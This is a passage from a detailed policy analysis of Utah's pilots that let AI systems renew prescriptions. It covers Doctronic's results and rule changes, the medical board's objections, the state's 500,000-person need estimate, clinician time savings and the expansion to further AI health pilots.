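It is also unclear whether the pilot is still running. Its 12-month term was due to end around 24 October 2026. Doctronic had to request an extension at least 30 days earlier, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had to decide before the term expired. In its FAQ, still online in late October, the office called any continuation "a decision this office has to make." Neither the office nor Doctronic seems to have announced a decision.

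An extension seems likely, since OAIP still lists Doctronic among its renewal pilots and has been approving similar ones. If the term ended in October, Doctronic had to give the state a final report on any lawsuits, complaints or harm to users by about 23 November. If Utah extended the agreement, that report may not be due for another year.

### What Utah changed along the way

Utah has tightened Doctronic's terms in several ways, mostly after outside criticism. The biggest change is that the AI now needs 250 prescriptions in each medication group to leave the first stage, instead of 250 in total. OAIP must still approve the move.

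The contract sorts the formulary into nine classes. If these are the groups OAIP means, Doctronic's physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance, nine times as many as before. But antidepressants would share a class with drugs for Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, migraine and motion sickness, so the AI's record on migraine tablets would help it qualify to renew sertraline without a prior check.

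OAIP also removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital. Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. Butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, can cause dependence. Both were on the list that clinicians had vetted before the launch, so the clinicians evidently missed some problems.

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record. It acknowledged that missing records matter most in long-term treatment, where the right decision may depend on changes in blood pressure or "mood stability." It still recommended a softer rule, under which Doctronic would ask new patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment. Patients could refuse both if the company recorded why. A strict rule would exclude many people without a regular doctor,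 a group that makes up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate the office cites.

That concern is reasonable, but another part of the office's argument is weaker. The office says a strict rule would add little safety because the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum, it proposes requiring blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on that formulary. It also proposes special screening questions for blood thinners and limits on steroids, but nothing comparable for antidepressants.

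The clearest improvement concerns liability. Doctronic said in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. OAIP proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions, changes consistent with its current ban on broad disclaimers.

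### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the board that advises Utah on licensing doctors signed a letter recommending that the state immediately suspend the Doctronic pilot "pending further discussion." The signers were eight physicians and three physician assistants.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained mainly that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that it considered renewals a clinical task requiring a licensed practitioner. It warned that patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years without a proper reassessment at each renewal.

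The complaint about consultation is hard to dismiss, because about two and a half months passed between the contract and the public announcement, which left plenty of time to tell the board. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic promised to share performance results with the board. Speaking only for himself, board chair Alan Smith told the Associated Press that members were essentially told "you don't have a say in it." The same article reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program.

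The complaint about reassessment is right in principle, but many patients don't get the care it describes. Clinics often renew prescriptions after only a brief look. As OAIP points out in its memorandum, Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorization, either for 30 days or in the amount last dispensed.

The directors of OAIP and DOPL refused the next day. In their reply, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, they gave these reasons:

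- A physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care.
- Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and Doctronic had adopted many of their suggestions.
- The state received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot at any time.
- The board's role was only advisory.

They also denied having any financial interest in the outcome. In a footnote, they raised an objection unrelated to the AI's safety, that such letters can be issued only through public meetings.

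The physician check was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week. Suspending it would have protected few patients, and the state would have lost data it needed. But the members were worried about the later stage, when the AI will send renewals without a prior check and this reason will no longer apply. The directors answered that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before that stage. They didn't define the phrase, and the contract doesn't set an agreement rate that would define it.

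Relations seem to have improved since then. Zach Boyd, OAIP's director, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a working group with the board because it didn't want any sense of "infighting." The group now meets regularly and comments on new proposals, which gives doctors a voice before Utah signs further agreements. The state has also asked the board to help assess how its current pilots are performing.

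In June, the American College of Physicians urged the board to keep up its pressure and oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair. It cited the May results, arguing that physicians' objections to some of the AI's approvals show why physicians should stay involved.

### Objections from the AMA and in *JAMA Health Forum*

The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organization, objected as soon as Utah announced the pilot. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever "clinical decisions are made without appropriate physician oversight." Margaret Busse, head of the Utah Department of Commerce, said in the same article that the state hoped to learn where AI could be used responsibly in "low-risk interactions" to cut costs and widen access.

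Whyte and Busse were partly addressing different questions. The risk of a renewal depends on the drug and the patient, and the pilot could help establish which renewals are low-risk. But Whyte also said that medicine requires accountability, and an agreement rate can't determine who should be held responsible for a mistake.

Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* on 19 March 2026, is more sympathetic. Mello, a Stanford law professor, accepts that many patients struggle to get renewals and writes that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand." But Stanford's summary of the paper lists several problems. Doctronic had little evidence of performance before the launch, and its terms disclaimed liability. There were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings. Automatic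 renewals could also remove a useful prompt for patients to come in for other care.

Utah doesn't seem to have replied to Mello directly, but it has since addressed much of this criticism. It commissioned the independent evaluation, published the five-month results and moved against the liability disclaimers. The state had promised in January to share its findings publicly. These steps can't make up for the lack of evidence before the launch, and the evaluation will be much more convincing once people can read it.

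The prompt to see a doctor is harder to replace. Doctronic says it isn't replacing patients' relationships with their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). Doctronic's contract limits how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician, but the number depends on the drug, which makes the limit less clear than Legion's six-month one.

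Mello also warned Marketplace about scope creep, in which approval of one modest use of AI quickly leads to much larger ones. Utah's record gives this concern some support. The state signed Legion's agreement in mid-March, about two months before it published Doctronic's results. In October it approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). OAIP may have learned from Doctronic's private reports, but it expanded the program before outsiders could read an independent evaluation of its first renewal pilot.

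### What carries over to psychiatric renewals

Doctronic's experience is most useful as a warning that Legion's thresholds may be hard to meet. If reviewers agreed with 91% of Legion's decisions, they would disagree on about 22 of the first 250 requests, but Legion's agreement with Utah allows only four. Legion's patients and drugs vary less than Doctronic's, so its rate may well be higher, but even 97% would be below the threshold.

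Legion's progress will probably also be slow. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage when Fierce Healthcare described it as seven months old. If Legion's term ends in March 2027, Legion will have about ten weeks.

Doctronic's escalation rate may also be a rough guide to Legion's. If Legion's AI escalated 28% of requests and each escalation took 15 minutes of a clinician's time, the average cost would be about $4 to $8 per request. Oskowitz's remark about tuning suggests how a company might try to reduce that cost.

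The safety results are much less applicable to Legion's AI, because they come from a different company's AI and nobody has published them by drug. Most of Doctronic's formulary treats physical conditions, so the results could come largely from renewals of blood pressure and cholesterol tablets. Poor performance on antidepressants might barely have changed the overall agreement rate.

The dangers also differ. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania. Doctronic's contract lists only general triggers for escalation, such as clinical complexity, conflicting information and possible drug complications. Some of Doctronic's patients may have been suicidal or manic, but the published results don't show whether the AI detected this.

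Legion's results may also be worse than Doctronic's, because OAIP's summary of Legion's process doesn't mention a search of pharmacy records like Doctronic's.

OAIP could probably settle some of this with data it already has or could request. It could publish Doctronic's agreement rates for antidepressants alone, how many of those patients reported suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, and what the AI did next. Even a few dozen cases would be more relevant to Legion than the combined results for all 190 or so drugs.

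## What psychiatrists, officials and the company say about need

Even good safety results for antidepressants would not show that patients need an AI to renew their prescriptions. The state argues that patients need it because Utah has too few mental health providers, renewals are slow, and software could free clinicians to see people with more serious problems. Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, calls the pilot critical to widening access for hundreds of thousands of people. Utah does have a shortage, but most of the people in the figure officials quote have no prescription to renew, so the pilot is more likely to help people already in treatment.

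### Where the figure of 500,000 comes from

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its summary of the agreement that most Utah counties have designated provider shortages, "leaving up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to behavioral healthcare." It cites no source, but the figure very probably comes from the *2023 Periodic Review* (2024), a study of professional licensing by the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review, which is in the same department. Margaret Busse, who heads the department, has given a range of 200,000 to 500,000, according to Deseret News.

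The licensing review gives these estimates:

| Group | Number of Utahns |
|---|---|
| People receiving behavioral health care | About 527,000 |
| People who think they need care but don't get it | About 206,000 |
| People who meet the criteria for a diagnosis but don't get care | About 515,000 |

The upper estimate of 500,000 includes people who may not want treatment. The reviewers acknowledge strong evidence that many people recover without treatment, so the figure may overstate how much care Utah needs to provide. They also didn't correct for double-counting people who needed treatment for both a mental illness and an addiction.

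The data are old, with figures for adults from 2018 and 2019 and for children from 2020 and 2021. Utah's population has grown since then, and the reviewers thought the pandemic had made these conditions more common. The true number could be higher or lower than 515,000.

A bigger problem for the state's argument is that these people, by definition, don't receive care. Patients can use Legion's AI only if a clinician has already prescribed them a drug, so nearly all its users will come from the 527,000 who do receive care. Exceptions will include people who take an antidepressant but can't get treatment for an addiction.

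Most of Utah's behavioral health shortage is among therapists and support workers, who don't prescribe, so automatic renewals can't save them time. The Utah Legislature's *SB26* (2024), a slide presentation on a licensing bill, puts the shortfall at about 8,000 workers: roughly 4,500 therapists, 2,500 support workers such as addiction counselors, and about 1,000 psychiatrists, psychologists and other advanced specialists. Even 8,000 more workers might not be enough, since NASHP's *Behavioral Health Workforce Data-Driven Policymaking*, a case study from a state health policy organization, links the figure of 2,500 support workers to the lower estimate of need.

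The number became less accurate as others repeated it. PYMNTS kept the words "up to", but Hart wrote that shortages had left 500,000 residents without access to mental health care. MacWaters told Hart that hundreds of thousands of Utahns live in shortage areas, but many people in those areas have a doctor and a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later page for the pilot makes only the more defensible claim that many parts of Utah lack enough providers.

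The licensing review contains a figure more relevant to Legion's service. In a federal survey in spring 2022, 29.1% of Utahns had taken a prescription drug for their mental health in the past month, compared with 23.1% nationally. That share of Utah's roughly 2.2 million adults would be about 640,000 people. Some of them take stimulants or other drugs that the pilot excludes, and many probably have no trouble with renewals. But a service that made renewals easier could have a very large number of users, even if it did nothing for people without treatment.

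### What the 67-day wait measures

Some coverage of the pilot cites a median wait of 67 days to see a psychiatrist. ChatAI gives this figure for new appointments and says patients risk missing doses while they wait.

*Low availability, long wait times, and high geographic disparity*, by Sun, Correll and colleagues, describes a study in which a researcher posed as a 33-year-old woman with depression and phoned psychiatrists' offices to ask for a first appointment. The calls were made between May and July 2022 in New York, California, North Dakota, Virginia and Wyoming. Of the 948 psychiatrists in the sample, 18.5% could see a new patient. The median wait was 67 days in person and 43 days by video or phone, and the longest was 392 days.

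This is good evidence that new patients struggle to find a psychiatrist, though it is four years old and doesn't cover Utah. It doesn't show that renewals are hard to get, because a patient who already has a psychiatrist doesn't need a new-patient appointment to get more sertraline. Many patients never seek a psychiatrist, because primary care providers write most psychiatric prescriptions in the United States, according to the Utah Legislature slides. Sun and colleagues did not include those providers or nurse practitioners.

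In an earlier launch post, Legion Health's founders correctly describe a similar figure, more than 60 days, as the wait for an "initial appointment". But Virtual Uncle's blog post *This Startup Just Got Permission to Let AI Renew Your Prozac* says most people get their refills by booking an appointment two months ahead, which appears to confuse new patients with established ones.

Much less information is available on how long renewals take. OAIP calls them "high-volume and high-friction" but gives no figures. The Los Angeles pharmacists and Texas Tech's psychiatry department usually need about two days, but those are organized services outside Utah, and some Utah clinics may be much slower. Researchers could phone a sample of them, as Sun and colleagues did, and ask how long a renewal takes and whether it requires a paid visit.

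### Who would gain from easier renewals

Brent Kious, the University of Utah psychiatrist, told Hart that the advantages of an AI renewal system "may be overstated". He suspects it won't improve access for the people who most need care. He thinks most psychiatrists are probably happy to renew a prescription without charge or an appointment, unless the patient worries them or the drug carries a meaningful risk. Utah doesn't let Legion's AI handle those cases.

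Someone with bipolar disorder who needs lithium can't use the service, and neither can someone who left a psychiatric hospital last month. Utah had good safety reasons for these exclusions, but they limit what the pilot can do about the shortage. These patients could benefit only if the pilot gave their clinicians more time.

Kious's account of ordinary practice is an informed guess, and clinics differ. Legion's founders say that stable patients may wait days or weeks and have to pay for a visit. Both accounts are probably true of some clinics, but neither Kious nor the founders give figures.

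If a clinic requires paid visits, the pilot would remove only some of them, because its patients must still see a clinician at least every six months. A patient whose psychiatrist requires a visit every three months could skip two of the four visits each year. The subscription costs $228 a year, so this patient would save money if each skipped visit cost more than $114. A patient whose clinic requires one visit a year would pay for the subscription and need an extra visit.

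The pilot could do more for patients who have lost their prescriber. A psychiatrist may retire, or a patient may change insurance and have to start again as a new patient. The old prescription can then run out during the 67-day wait for a first appointment. *Understanding the time period preceding psychiatric hospitalization*, an interview study of people who went to hospital with suicidal thoughts, reports that some had stopped receiving medication when their prescriber was no longer available. The study doesn't show how often this happens or whether losing the prescriber caused the crisis, and Legion would have to turn these patients away for a year after their hospital stay.

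Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, may find it especially hard to find a new clinician. Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2024) describes research in four large US cities, where callers contacted clinicians whom Medicaid plans listed as available. Only 18% were reachable, accepted Medicaid and offered an appointment, and some waits lasted up to six months. Legion's $19 a month would be a bigger obstacle for these patients than for most.

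Suppose a woman in rural Rich County has taken escitalopram for three years and her psychiatrist retires. The county has one behavioral health provider for every 2,600 residents, according to the Utah Legislature slides. If she has to wait 67 days for a new psychiatrist, two or three 30-day renewals from Legion would keep her supplied. But the pilot's six-month limit may run from her last visit to a clinician. If that visit was four months ago, she would have only about 60 days left, about a week less than the wait.

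A family doctor could also renew her prescription, and a Utah pharmacist may be able to dispense an emergency supply. Legion's AI would help most if she had no family doctor or couldn't get an appointment in time.

OAIP could measure this benefit by requiring Legion to ask its users whether they still have a prescriber, and how they would have got the drug without the AI. If 30% had no prescriber, the access argument would be fairly strong. If only 2% lacked one, Legion would mostly be selling convenience, which can be worth paying for but wouldn't do much about a shortage of care.

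### How much clinician time the AI could free

The state also argues that clinicians who spend less time on renewals will have more time for complex cases. They can save little time during the staged review, because a clinician checks each of the first 1,250 requests.

A rough calculation shows how much clinician time the AI might save later. Suppose Legion handles 10,000 renewals a year, and each would otherwise have taken a clinician six minutes, the pace of the Los Angeles pharmacists. Before escalations, the AI would save 1,000 hours a year, about half of one full-time job. If it escalated one request in ten and each escalation took 15 minutes, clinicians would spend 250 hours on escalations. At Doctronic's escalation rate of 28%, they would spend 700. That would leave a saving of 300 to 750 hours, minus the time needed to check the monthly sample.

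A first appointment at Legion's clinic lasts an hour, so that time is enough for at most 300 to 750 first appointments a year. Even the lower estimate of unmet need is 206,000 people.

The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the time saved would be spread across many clinicians. A psychiatrist with five fewer renewals a week would save half an hour, which could easily go to paperwork. Much of the time saved would go to family doctors, since they write most of these prescriptions. Legion's clinicians would also be reviewing samples and handling escalations instead of seeing new patients.

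Adding prescribers would be a more direct solution. The Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review recommended letting psychologists with extra training prescribe some psychiatric drugs, and the 2024 licensing bill included that proposal. These psychologists could start medication for patients who have no prescription. Legion's human clinicians could do this too if the company expands its clinic to Utah, which might improve access more than its AI would.

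### What experts have said

Kious told Hart that automated renewal "could be safe in principle, but it all depends on the details," and that it feels "a bit like alchemy right now." He called for more testing, and Legion has published no test results since then.

John Torous, the director of digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, questioned whether any AI can understand the individual circumstances behind a person's medication plan, and said, "I would personally avoid it for now." He advised that patients who have found a treatment that works should probably stay with the clinician who provides it. This advice doesn't help someone who has just lost their clinician, though it is sensible for people who still have one.

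Both psychiatrists also raised concerns about over-treatment, and Kious worried that patients might answer the chatbot inaccurately. They spoke in April and had no data from Legion's system, so their comments are informed opinions that results from the pilot could change.

Much of the expert criticism of Legion in the news comes from Hart's article. Tangermann's *Startup Approved to Let AI System Prescribe Psychiatric Medication* quotes the same two psychiatrists and credits The Verge for their comments. Tangermann also makes Torous's personal preference sound firmer, writing that Torous had "advised patients to stay away". Someone who read both articles might think there had been two sets of interviews. Neither article quotes a patient, a pharmacist or a psychiatrist who supports the pilot.

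Two psychiatrists can't represent their whole profession. The American Medical Association, the American College of Physicians and Utah's medical board have all objected to AI renewals, but they were objecting to Doctronic's. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Marketplace that most of the drugs on Doctronic's list are low risk. Her comment may also apply to Legion's list, because it contains no opioids or heart rhythm drugs, but the risk in psychiatry often comes more from the patient's condition than from the drug.

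The pilot's most prominent supporters are the officials who approved it and the company that will sell the service. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's wider effort. Their participation makes the program more credible, but it isn't an endorsement of Legion's AI.

### Whether renewals lead to something larger

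The state's figure of 500,000 is a reason to let AI do much more than this pilot allows. To reach people without treatment, an AI would have to evaluate them and start them on a drug, and Utah forbids Legion's AI to do either.

Legion's founders clearly see the pilot as a step toward wider use of AI in medicine. The company describes its business on the Y Combinator page as "autonomous medical care, starting with psychiatry." Yash Patel, its chief executive, has called the pilot "the beginning of something much bigger than refills," according to Hart. In a New York Post interview reported by ChatAI, MacWaters predicted that every patient will have AI working on their behalf within five years.

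Events since June have put Mello's warning about scope creep to an early test. By 9 October 2026, when Bruce wrote about the state's program, less than a year had passed since Doctronic signed its contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now lists these clinical pilots in its answers to common questions:

| Company | What Utah allows its AI to do |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew almost 200 common drugs |
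| Legion Health | Renew 15 psychiatric drugs |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and start treatment with creams and gels |
| Expect Fitness | Assess patients and provide physical therapy exercises |

August AI's pilot adds another company to a task that Utah had already allowed. Nolla's pilot is a bigger change because its AI can issue a prescription that no human has written before. In about a year, Utah went from letting AI repeat a doctor's decision to letting it make the initial one, which is close to what Mello described.

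However, Nolla's pilot is a fairly safe place for Utah to start. The AI can't prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. It must turn away or escalate minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. Its early checks are also stricter than Legion's. The changes that OAIP lists for Doctronic's contract all made that pilot more cautious. Utah has approved new uses quickly, but it doesn't appear to have loosened the rules of an existing pilot.

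In response to the worry about expansion, OAIP says each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, and "grants nothing to anyone else." So Nolla's permission to start acne treatment doesn't allow Legion to start anyone on sertraline, and Legion would need new terms from the state before its AI could change a dose.

But Mello worries about a shift in what people accept, which separate contracts don't prevent. A company that wants its AI to start patients on antidepressants could cite Nolla as a precedent, even though Nolla's contract gives that company no rights. OAIP says that "nothing is excluded forever", while promising to require more evidence as the risk rises. That promise is the safeguard, but the public can't easily check whether OAIP keeps it without the independent evaluation of Doctronic.

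Expansion to other states is less advanced. Doctronic was in talks with Arizona and Wyoming in June, according to Marketplace. Legion also plans to enter more states, according to Constantin, though perhaps only with its human clinic. Officials deciding whether to allow AI renewals in their own state will probably ask what happened in Utah, but the results for psychiatric drugs are not yet known.
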